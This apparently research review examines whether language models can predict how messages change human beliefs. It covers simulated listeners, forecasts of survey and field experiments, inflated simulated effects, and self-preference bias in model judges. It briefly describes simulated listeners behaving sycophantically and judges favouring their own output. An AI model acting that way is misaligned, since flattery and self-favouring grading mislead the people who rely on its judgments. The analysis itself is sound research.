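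The eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so a second model asked to check the first is likely to repeat many of its mistakes. None of these models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026. But even GPT-5.5 did poorly, and showing that its successors do better would require new comparisons with people.

### What agreement with human ratings can mean

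Bozdag and colleagues report in an appendix that their model judges failed, but they conclude that models can measure persuasion if they play the listener instead of grading the text. One model argues for a claim, and another rates its own support for the claim from 1 to 5 as the conversation goes on. The researchers report that these ratings agree substantially with human ratings.

Those ratings came from twelve graduate students, who read 125 conversations between models and judged whether each of the listener's messages supported the claim, opposed it or was neutral. Their judgments matched the listener's own reports 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. This is good evidence that the number a simulated listener reports matches what it writes. It doesn't show that a person would have reacted to the same arguments in the same way, because the students weren't rating changes in their own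 views.

A second comparison does involve human opinion change. The method ranked Claude 3 Opus above Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2, the same order as in Anthropic's human experiment. However, a random ranking of three models would match one time in six. The comparison also averages over hundreds of claims, and ranking models that way is easier than picking the better of two arguments.

The order may also reflect general ability more than persuasiveness. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine automated tests of persuasion, including Bozdag and colleagues', and ran them on the same fifteen models. Rankings from the adapted Bozdag test correlated at 0.90 with scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and following instructions. More capable models may be more persuasive, but a method could produce this ranking without measuring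 what persuades people.

Campaign researchers have long faced a similar problem with human judges. Before launching a health campaign, organisers often ask people how convincing each draft message is, because measuring changes in attitude is more expensive. These ratings are called *perceived persuasiveness*, and the change a message causes is called *actual persuasiveness*. The meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and attitudes after correcting for measurement error, and concluded that the ratings are useful.

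*Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that correlations across individuals cannot show whether the message people rate highest is the one that works best. In an invented example, two groups that are alike at the start each read a different anti-smoking message. Half of each group already wants to quit. Everyone then rates the message they read and their own desire to quit from 1 to 7.

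| Message and reader | Rating of the message | Desire to quit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A, already wanted to quit | 7 | 6 |
| A, did not want to quit | 3 | 2 |
| B, already wanted to quit | 6 | 7 |
| B, did not want to quit | 2 | 3 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.88, because people who want to quit give high numbers to both questions. But message A gets the higher average rating (5 against 4) even though message B leaves people with a stronger desire to quit (5 against 4), so a campaign that chose by ratings would pick the less effective message.

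A model that has learned to imitate human ratings would have the same problem. In a test that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, GPT-4o compared written justifications for a debating position and agreed with 77% of 211 human verdicts, a kappa of 0.62. GPT-5.5's kappa was 0.178 when it judged whether replies had changed anyone's view. The texts and tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but Dementaviciute and colleagues report the same pattern across the field, where methods that score arguments agree strongly with people and methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour have mixed results. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a review of automated methods, lists 30 of them from 27 papers, and it is often unknown how their measures relate to changes in human opinion.

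### Simulated listeners and measured belief change

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, an experimental platform for tracking how opinions change during a conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5 argued with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and they rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. People in the control condition rated a claim while discussing an unrelated topic. GPT-5's arguments changed opinions significantly more than the control conversations did.

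The researchers sorted 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed over time. In one group, 44 people ended an average of only 4 points closer to GPT-5's position. The other 40 moved by 44 points, mostly early on, before drifting partly back. The average across both groups was about 23 points, which is far from the average for either group.

Moore and colleagues then compared three kinds of simulated listener. Two were ordinary language models told to play a person with a given starting opinion, and one of these was also given information about related beliefs. The third used a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked probabilities. For the claim about social media, the network might include the belief that short videos reduce attention span, so a change in that belief also affects the main one. A language model breaks each message into separate points. A fixed rule then determines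 how much to raise or lower the probabilities, based on each point's relevance, its strength and the listener's susceptibility to that style of argument. The language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, scored how human each conversation and its belief changes seemed. The Bayesian listener scored 81 out of 100, real people 80, and the ordinary simulated listeners 64 to 65. These scores are reliable only if GPT-5.4 can recognize how people's beliefs change, and it is uncertain whether it can.

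The Bayesian and ordinary simulated listeners matched measured human beliefs almost equally well. The researchers gave each simulated listener a real participant's starting beliefs, then compared its final beliefs with those of another person who had started with similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian listener and 0.145 for both ordinary listeners, compared with 0.151 when one person's outcome was used to predict another's. The test covered a single claim, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot. The result gives little support to their broader statement that ordinary simulated listeners fail to reproduce how human beliefs change.

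Stronger evidence against the ordinary listeners comes from a persuader that gave no arguments and only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. Both ordinary listeners moved further for this persuader than for GPT-5, by 8 and 10 points out of 100, while the Bayesian listener moved 7 points less. In one case about internet censorship, an ordinary listener stayed at 3 out of 100 when GPT-5 argued with it but went to 92 when the persuader repeated itself. The researchers did not test the repeated statements on people, so we don't know how far the listeners should have moved. Still, bare repetition seems unlikely to persuade people better than GPT-5's arguments do, and the result looks like sycophancy.

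The flaw would matter to anyone who used simulated listeners to choose a persuader. Moore and colleagues compared the repeating program with five advanced language models. The program came second with one ordinary listener, first with the other, and last with the Bayesian listener. A company that trained a model to persuade ordinary simulated listeners could end up rewarding it for repeating itself.

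Other automated tests also differ on which model is the most persuasive. Across the eight reliable tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, the average correlation between two rankings of the fifteen models was 0.25. Capable models sometimes refuse to deceive or manipulate, which lowers their scores regardless of how well they judge listeners. This explains some of the differences between rankings, but leaving out direct refusals and empty answers raised the correlation only to 0.34.

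### Persuading without knowing the listener

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that messages by models and by people were, on average, almost equally persuasive (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09), although results varied a lot between studies. But the experiments in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* show that a model can persuade as well as a person without understanding the audience as well. *Theory of mind* is the ability to understand behaviour through what others believe and want, and "planning" means using that understanding to change someone's mind.

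In the experiments, a persuader tried to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knew all the effects of each proposal, while the listener knew only some. To succeed reliably, the persuader had to reveal two particular facts and hold back others, because a listener who learned everything would choose a different proposal. In one condition the persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted, and in the other it had to ask.

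The first listener was a program that always chose the best proposal according to its assigned values and the facts it had. OpenAI's o3 persuaded it in 65% of games when the program's knowledge and values were visible, but in 6% when they were hidden. Human persuaders succeeded in 22% of games in the visible condition and 29% in the hidden one. They asked more questions and revealed fewer facts than o3 in the hidden condition.

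Human listeners were much easier for o3 to persuade than the program was. When people played the role with assigned values that o3 could not see, o3 succeeded in 51% of games, compared with 34% for human persuaders. When listeners acted on their own values, o3 succeeded in 43% of games and human persuaders in 37%. Neither difference was statistically significant. o3 asked these listeners less than one question per game about what they knew or wanted, but revealed four or five facts. The researchers calculated that the messages o3 sent to people with assigned values would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

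People made the task easier partly by volunteering information and partly by accepting proposals that suited both sides. They rarely, if ever, chose worse than the program would have with the same facts, so o3 was not simply exploiting bad decisions. The evidence is limited because the researchers had to exclude more than half of the games with human listeners, and o3 may have failed with the program because it had trouble planning or dealing with an unusually unhelpful partner. But the experiments show why a model's success in persuading people is poor evidence that it can predict whom it will persuade. Nobody asked o3 how its listeners would choose, so the experiments did not test that ability directly.

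No published study appears to have asked a model to estimate how far a listener's opinion moved during their conversation. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) comes close. Models debated people, the researchers measured the effect on the people's beliefs, and various models then scored the transcripts. But the models scored things such as the strength of the arguments, and the researchers compared those scores with human assessments of the same debates. Models have also estimated their chances of winning debates against other models, with no human listener.

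The missing experiment would not be hard to run. For example, PersuasionTrace could have asked GPT-5 to guess each person's rating after every message, then compared the guess with the rating the person gave.

### When good corrections don't help

A model may get the facts of a correction right but misjudge how it will affect people. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with or without a fact check by ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact checks by humans did.

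Some of the harm came from ChatGPT's mistakes and uncertain answers. People believed true headlines less when it wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it gave an uncertain answer, even though that may have been the most honest answer available. A developer who looked only at the 90% figure would have expected the fact checks to help.

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested a different kind of correction in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*. Counterspeech is a reply that urges the author of a hateful post to reconsider. In a field experiment with 2,664 users of the social network X, some received a reply that a language model had tailored to their post, others received a fixed, generic message, and a control group received no reply. The replies appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. The researchers then checked whether people deleted the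 post and whether their later language became less toxic.

The generic warning reduced hate speech, but the tailored replies did not and may have made some behaviour worse. Someone comparing the two texts might well prefer the tailored reply because it responds to what the person wrote. They would then have chosen the less effective option, as with the anti-smoking messages.

Neither experiment tests self-assessment, because neither team asked the model to predict what its corrections would do.

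## Do models overestimate the effects of interventions they did not write?

Researchers have used language models to predict the results of hundreds of experiments in which people wrote the messages and scenarios, so bias toward a model's own writing could not affect the predictions. If models still overestimate the effects, o3-mini's errors about its own headlines may reflect a general problem with using models to simulate people.

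### GPT-4 and 70 survey experiments

The strongest results for model forecasts come from a July 2026 *Nature* paper in which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments. The experiments measured 469 effects in 119,330 people. They make a good benchmark because they were preregistered and used nationally representative samples, so their results are less likely than most to be flukes or to depend on an unusual group of participants.

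GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, covered a slightly different set of 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. A straight-line rescaling of the predictions would therefore account for about 72% (0.85 squared) of the variation in the actual effects.

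Memorization is unlikely to explain the high correlations. In the earlier version, the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The *Nature* paper also found high correlations for studies that had not been published or posted before the training data cutoff, and it found high correlations for prominent open-weight models.

Models may be able to forecast effects without role-play. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models to forecast the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous model.

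GPT-4 was less accurate about the size of effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* paper, puts the simulated effects at around twice the size of the real ones. When o3-mini simulated conservatives' responses to headlines it had reframed, it overestimated the effects by factors of 1.2 to 2.5. The models and outcomes differ, but a model can evidently make an error this large when judging interventions it did not write.

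Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested model predictions on 15 *megastudies*, experiments that each test many interventions against the same outcome. Correlations across the 606 effects were lower than for the 70 survey experiments, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy is closer to the problem of choosing among a model's drafts, because all the candidates have the same purpose. The survey experiments cover many subjects, so part of a high correlation can come from predicting that some kinds of intervention move people more than others, which helps less when the candidates are all alike.

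### Effects that people did not show

A model can also predict an effect where there is none. Cui, Li and Zhou compared model simulations with 156 psychology and management experiments (*Nature Computational Science*, 2025). The simulations reproduced 73 to 81% of main effects, depending on the model, but only 46 to 63% of *interactions*, in which one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a message might work on anxious readers but not on calm ones.

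The simulated effects were too large as well. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), an earlier version that covered 154 experiments, found that most of GPT-4's effects were above the original study's 95% interval. Some of the original effects were probably exaggerated, because journals prefer striking results. Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, describes a large replication project with similar success rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science. Where a published effect is larger than the true one, a simulated effect that exceeds the published one overstates the true effect by even more.

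GPT-4 also produced significant effects in 71.6% of the cases where people had shown none, close to the 76.0% of main effects that it reproduced. A significant result in the simulation is therefore, by itself, very weak evidence that people would show the effect. Some of the original null results may have been real effects that a small sample missed, but probably not most of them.

Most of these experiments recorded answers to questions about a scenario. Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, such as whether housing vouchers change how many recipients have jobs. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested one of OpenAI's GPT models on 1,261 conclusions from 276 economics papers. The model read a description of each experiment and chose from three options: the true conclusion, its reverse, and a statement that the two variables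 were unrelated. It chose correctly 78% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. It had the most trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The researchers removed all numerical sizes from the conclusions, so the 78% measures only how well the model predicted the direction of effects.

### Foreign-policy decisions

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 30 November 2026) separates the direction of an effect from the question of who responds to it. In the study, GPT-4o repeated three experiments by Kertzer and colleagues on why people lean towards aggressive foreign policies. The first describes the options for dealing with an epidemic in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The second asks whether a harmful military incident was deliberate, and varies the number of deaths it caused. The third attributes the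 same proposal to different authors, to see whether people rate it lower when it comes from an adversary.

Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o profiles based on real participants' survey answers. When participants decided alone, the simulation matched the human results in all three experiments. Talk of lives lost increased risk-taking, deaths affected judgments of intent, and who wrote the proposal made no significant difference. They then simulated discussion groups, some of equals and others with a leader who heard advice and decided. The simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons, and in four of them it also matched in statistical significance.

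The simulation was much less informative about individuals. The researchers checked 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal characteristic, such as age or ideology, to see whether the characteristic changed the response. People and the simulation agreed on 91 combinations (84%), all of them cases where neither had a significant result. Six combinations had a significant result only in people, eleven only in the simulation, and none in both. The simulated effects also did not match the human ones in size. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people.

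### Why realistic answers can give wrong effects

When a message is new, there is no measured effect to check a simulation against, so researchers usually check whether the simulated answers resemble human answers to similar questions. Hullman and colleagues describe a "validate-then-simulate" approach, in which researchers treat simulated and human participants as interchangeable once the model has done reasonably well in a related setting. Li and Ji argue that this inference fails, and their climate data let them test each step.

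The first step is a matter of definition. Because a treatment effect is a difference between conditions, the error in a simulated effect is a difference between two errors:

error in the effect = error with the message − error without the message

If simulated people are 10 points too enthusiastic in both conditions, the errors cancel and the estimated effect is exactly right. Much smaller errors in opposite directions add up, so answers that look far more realistic can give a worse estimate. Perfectly realistic answers in both conditions would guarantee the right estimate, but before an experiment the only human answers available for comparison are usually from people who have not seen the message.

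Across countries, simulations with more realistic answers were barely more accurate about effects. The correlation between error in the answers and error in the estimated effects was 0.10, and only three of the ten countries where GPT-4o mini's answers were most realistic were also among the ten where its estimated effects were most accurate. Two further climate experiments, with 20,785 people, showed no consistent relationship either.

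Li and Ji then imitated a developer who has to pick a prompt in advance. They tried various prompts on people from the control group and selected two for further testing. One added the real answers of six similar people. The other told the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs, their sense of obligation and finally their behaviour. The prompt with real answers produced the most realistic individuals in all three models, so a developer would have chosen it. On a task in which participants could earn up to eight trees for planting, it raised Claude 3 Haiku's error in estimating the effect from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. The reasoning prompt gave the most accurate effects overall, with errors of 5.4 to 5.8 points, but it made GPT-4o mini's simulated people far too consistent. Their belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.75 with the number of trees they earned,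 compared with 0.11 among real participants.

Li and Ji conclude that only a comparison with measured effects can show that a simulation estimates effects well. Their data support this only for climate messages and small, inexpensive models, and newer models might behave differently. But the reasoning applies to any model, since any simulation can make different errors in the two conditions.

Their main figures do not show the direction of errors, so they are not direct evidence of overestimation. The simulations overestimated how much some messages changed beliefs and support for climate policies, but underestimated how much behaviour changed when people wrote a letter as their future selves. Li and Ji suggest that models are better at predicting the effects of interventions that work through their text, such as a statement about what other people do, than of those that rely on a person's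 own experience or imagination.

### Why might simulated people react too strongly?

Nobody has established why simulated effects tend to be too large. Any explanation has to account for exceptions such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose simulated readers changed their estimates of public support for climate action much less than real readers did.

One possible cause of the overestimates is that simulated participants attend to every word. A person answering an online survey may skim the message or forget it before reaching the questions, but a simulated participant gets the message and the questions in one short prompt. Suppose a message adds 4 points among people who take it in, but only half of them do. The average effect is 2 points, but a simulation in which everyone takes it in would give 4. Inattention could produce an overestimate as large as GPT-4's.

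The evidence for this is indirect. The idea fits o3-mini's response to milder synonyms that real readers ignored. In the simulated foreign-policy discussions that Zhu and colleagues examined, participants judging the military incident focused on the phrase "without further information", called for more facts and gave less weight to the deaths. In groups of equals, however, the deaths significantly affected real people's judgments but had no effect on those of simulated participants, so close reading may sometimes shrink an effect.

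Models can also be less sensitive to wording than people are. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, and the models' ratings then matched human ratings less well. According to Cummins's summary, people adjusted their judgments to the new meaning, while the models tended to give nearly the same ratings as before. The models may have seen the original scenarios in training and responded to the new versions' resemblance to them.

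Researchers have not tested whether people's inattention explains why models overestimate effects. They could do so by randomly assigning some people to answer comprehension questions about the message before giving their opinion. If inattention is the cause, the effect among those people should be closer to the simulated effect.

#### Smaller differences between people

Simulated people often differ from one another less than real people do. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, drew attention to this in GPT-3.5. It matters because researchers who compare experiments with different rating scales often divide each effect by the standard deviation of the answers. The result is a *standardised effect*, known as Cohen's d:

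d = difference between the averages / standard deviation

In the example below, a message raises the average rating by 0.2 points among both real and simulated people. The last row is the difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. Values above about 2 count as significant.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
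| Standard deviation | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Standardised effect (d) | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Test result with 100 people per group | 0.94 | 2.83 |

The simulation predicts the change in ratings perfectly, but its standardised effect is three times too large. It also makes a non-significant result significant. A narrow spread of ratings could therefore explain many of the significant effects that GPT-4 produced where people had shown none, and perhaps some of the inflation that Cui, Li and Zhou found.

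It cannot explain overestimates in raw scale points, because the first row of the table does not use the standard deviation. o3-mini's exaggerated gain in trust from milder headlines and the percentage-point effects in Li and Ji's study are both differences between averages, so those errors must have another cause.

A narrow spread might still inflate raw effects indirectly. On a seven-point scale, someone who already answers 7 cannot go higher. If simulated people mostly answer near the middle, more of them have room to move. Whether this happens would depend on where the answers lie as well as how widely they spread, and it appears to be untested.

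Zhu and colleagues found that members of simulated groups gave more similar answers than members of real groups in two of the three experiments. But in the epidemic experiment, simulated groups with a leader disagreed slightly more than real ones, with an average variance of 0.178 compared with 0.142.

#### Stereotyped people

Simulated people may behave more consistently with a type than real people do. In the headline study, o3-mini's simulated readers responded more strongly when their profiles described a strong political identity, which suggests this. Li and Ji's data contain a clearer example. Even with the basic prompt, the correlation between belief in climate change and the number of trees earned was 0.39 for GPT-4o mini's simulated people and 0.11 for real people. Real people often accept that the climate is changing and do nothing about it. If simulated people act once they are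 convinced, a message that changes only beliefs in real people will appear in the simulation to change behaviour too.

Li and Ji tested this explanation by telling the model that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes do. The error in its estimate of the effect on behaviour fell by 2.06 points for a message about the scientific consensus and stayed almost the same for a message about changing social norms. The error rose by 8.05 points for the letter from one's future self, because the model had already underestimated that effect. An exaggerated link between attitudes and behaviour therefore explains at most part of the problem.

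Models can inflate effects without detailed stereotypes. Cui, Li and Zhou's simulations did so with profiles that, according to Chen, Hu and Lu, identified participants only as students or adults. In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o without a profile responded significantly to the foreign-policy proposal's author, although people had not. This false effect disappeared when the prompt included a participant's background.

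#### What the models learned from

Language models learn about experiments partly from published papers and news reports, which favour studies that found an effect. A model trained on them could come to expect most interventions to work well. This is plausible because the replication results that Dolan describes suggest that a reader who trusted the literature would believe in many effects that are absent or smaller than reported.

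No study here tests whether this affects predictions. The high correlations for unpublished studies rule out simple recall of those results, but not a general expectation of large effects. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without a large body of null results, then compare their predictions. The explanation also seems to fit forecasts better than role-play. A model forecasting an experiment may draw on what it has learned about experiments, while a simulated participant sees only one version of the message and may have no sign that it is in an experiment.

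The training that turns a text-continuing model into a helpful assistant could also matter. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study based on experiments with about 208,000 participants, in which this training made models worse at reproducing human behaviour. The loss grew with each generation, which may help explain why GPT-5 was no better than older models at simulating readers of the headlines. The study concerns human behaviour in general, so the link to inflated effects is a guess. The sycophancy seen in simulated listeners is one possible link, since it would make a simulated participant overreact to any persuasive message.

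### How much depends on the set-up?

The size of the error also depends on how researchers build the simulation. Among 85 people, belief that the world is just had a correlation of 0.26 with a measure of racial preference. Across Cummins's 252 combinations of settings, the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One set-up with GPT-3.5 gave 0.24, close to the human result. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Changing only the temperature of that set-up in one direction gave 0.00, and changing it in the other gave −0.18.

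Some of this apparent error comes from the small human sample. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the typical simulation was off by 0.26. But chance in the human data cannot explain why different set-ups give such different results when they simulate the same people.

Cummins also tried 66 ways of rerunning part of Argyle and colleagues' well-known simulation of American survey respondents. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, and a researcher could have defended the choices behind either figure.

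Both of Cummins's tests concern relationships between survey answers, without any intervention. Li and Ji's results show that simulated treatment effects are just as sensitive to the method of simulation. The same model, simulating the same people, had an error of 8.4 or 44.2 points depending on whether the prompt included other people's answers. The factor of two that Bickley reports therefore describes GPT-4 with one method of simulation, and it may not hold for other models or methods. Hewitt and colleagues offer a public web tool for predicting experiments, but to limit costs it runs on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than the one that produced their correlation of 0.85.

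This flexibility could also make published simulations look more accurate than new ones will be. Researchers who already know the human result can adjust the prompt until the simulation matches it, perhaps without realising how much they are relying on that result. Someone testing a new message doesn't yet have a human result to match.

Repeating a simulation is not an adequate check of its accuracy. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog post, describes how Jahn and colleagues ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with people and with respondents simulated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming as good at reproducing people's.

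Chen, Hu and Lu found a similar pattern when they asked the model each question about a field experiment several times. The model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. On that 18%, a researcher who took agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy would have been confident in the wrong answer.

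## How does this differ from using a model as a judge, and is the error favouritism?

Developers seldom estimate how a model's writing will affect people. More often they have another model, or the same one, grade it (LLM-as-judge). Judge models sometimes favour their own output, which researchers call *self-preference*. This is unlikely to be the main reason o3-mini overestimated the effects of its own headlines, because models also overestimate the effects of messages that people wrote.

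### How models grade texts

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compare the usual ways of grading. In *direct assessment*, the judge gives a single text a score. In *pairwise comparison*, it picks the better of two texts. Judges often favour whichever text comes first or last, so careful researchers run each comparison twice with the order swapped. In *rubric-based evaluation*, the judge works through a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply to a patient recommends seeing a doctor.

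Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Researchers validate a model judge by having it rate texts that people have already rated and counting how often the ratings agree. Yang and colleagues cite results from MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, in which GPT-4 agreed with human raters 80–85% of the time. Two human raters agreed with each other 81–82% of the time.

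Agreement is often lower than this. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven models of that time on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection it assembled of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items. The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last column shows how well one person agreed with the combined verdict of all the raters, for datasets where the researchers could estimate this.

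| What the raters judged | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply follows an instruction | 0.84 | – |
| The same, with examples designed to mislead | 0.58 | – |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Replies in a conversation on a set topic | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of answers to medical questions | 0.01 | – |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | −0.24 | 0.27 |

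GPT-4o was about as good as one person at checking summaries, but when judging the safety of conversations, it agreed with people less often than expected by chance. Refusals explain some of the low scores, because models often replied to medical questions with an explanation instead of a verdict, and the researchers replaced each missing verdict with a random one.

Other results are more discouraging for using a model to grade its own persuasive messages. All the models agreed with people less about machine-written text than about human-written text. Their scores for how engaging a text is, perhaps the quality closest to persuasiveness, consistently correlated weakly with people's scores. Bavaresco and colleagues take the gap between human and machine text as a sign that models favour machine writing, though the two sets of texts also came from different tasks. They recommend checking a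 judge against human ratings for each new task before relying on it.

### Why a good judge can be wrong about an effect

A model judge that agrees with human raters can predict what people think of a text. But ratings don't measure the text's effect on people, which requires a comparison with people who never saw it.

Suppose a city has a model write a leaflet urging drivers to wear seat belts, and both human raters and a model judge give it 9 out of 10 for persuasiveness. If 98% of the city's drivers already wear seat belts, the leaflet can raise that figure by 2 points at most, and it may have no effect even though the judge and the raters agree perfectly. In a pairwise comparison, the judge can still pick a winner when neither leaflet would change anyone's behaviour. A rubric could include whether the leaflet answers a common reason for not wearing a belt, but the number of criteria a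 leaflet meets can't be converted into the number of drivers who would start wearing one.

Models and raters may also agree because they share similar biases, as Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge. If polished prose impresses both, they will choose the same leaflet whether or not polish makes anyone wear a seat belt. JUDGE-BENCH would count this agreement as a success because it compares models' judgments with those of raters, not with changes in behaviour.

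Favouritism is a separate problem. A judge could rate every text except its own in line with human opinion, or it could treat every author equally and still be unable to tell which texts change people's minds.

### Measuring favouritism

A model that often picks its own answer may simply write better answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract the rate at which the model deserves to win:

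self-preference bias = how often the judge picks its own answer − how often its answer is really better

The table shows three models judging their own answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday chatbot requests. The combined verdict of three other models served as the standard for which answers were really better.

| Judge | Picked its own answer | Own answer was better | Bias (points) |
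|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |

QwQ-32B chose its own answer almost every time, and the choice was nearly always justified. The DeepSeek model chose its own answer far less often but showed more bias. Small differences in the last column may not be reliable, because the three models' combined verdict only approximates the truth. People who judged 100 pairs of answers picked the same winner as the three models in 74% of cases.

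The formula can also show bias where there is none, especially for weak judges. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones and picks at random chooses its own answer 50% of the time. If its answers are really better only 20% of the time, the formula gives it a bias of 30 points, although it has no preference for its own answers. Chen and colleagues measured a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, which is roughly what random choice would produce if its answers were almost never better.

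### A control for weak judges

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a way to separate favouritism from guessing. They start with questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and record how likely the judge is to vote for its own answer anyway. Then they replace that answer with one from another model that also lost to the same competitor, and ask the judge again. The question is just as hard as before, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to favour. Any extra support for its own answer is evidence of self-preference:

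surplus = support for its own inferior answer − support for another model's inferior answer

They applied this control to the data and methods of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. The middle column below is calculated from the other two.

| Judge and task | Support for its own inferior answer | Support for another model's | Surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, everyday requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
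| Gemma 2 27B, knowledge questions | 43.2% | 42.3% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B chose almost at random. Google's Gemma 2 27B made many mistakes in its own favour, but it made almost as many in favour of other models. Qwen2.5-72B did favour itself. GPT-4 was more likely to choose an inferior summary by another model than an inferior one of its own.

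On average, the control accounts for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. The paper's abstract could suggest the opposite, because it links the 89.6% to the results that stay statistically significant, as though most of the bias had survived. But the introduction attributes the 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty, and the conclusion gives 10.4% as the part that exceeds the control. Results for individual tasks fit this interpretation. Measured self-preference fell by an average of 98.8% in mathematics, 79.2% on everyday requests and 67.6% on questions that test truthfulness.

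The 10.4% is an average over very different judges, and 44% of the experiments showed no surplus or a negative one, so it shouldn't be taken as the bias of a typical model. Qwen2.5-72B kept between 31% and 40% of its measured self-preference on tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming, though it got only 20 of the mathematics questions wrong.

The control has its own weakness, because two answers can both lose to a competitor without being equally bad. For example, GPT-4 may have preferred the other models' summaries because they were better than its own. Roytburg and colleagues matched the answers more strictly and got similar results, but on subjective tasks they still relied on other models to judge which answers were inferior.

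#### Are more capable judges fairer?

Without the control, larger models looked fairer. Chen and colleagues found that bias fell from 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model, but much of that decline may be because larger models guessed less. With the control, the larger Qwen2.5 models tended to have larger surpluses.

Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give answers from 20 models a score out of 10, and treated two answers as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. They then measured how often a judge picked its own answer from such a pair, and compared this with a baseline from pairs written by other models. Capable judges were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. Asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time reduced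 the bias by an average of 31.5%.

#### Favouritism with a checklist

Rubrics leave less room for taste, but they don't remove favouritism. Pombal and colleagues tested twelve judges on criteria that a computer program could check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often each judge passed work that had failed the program's check, then divided the rate for the judge's own work by the rate for work from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

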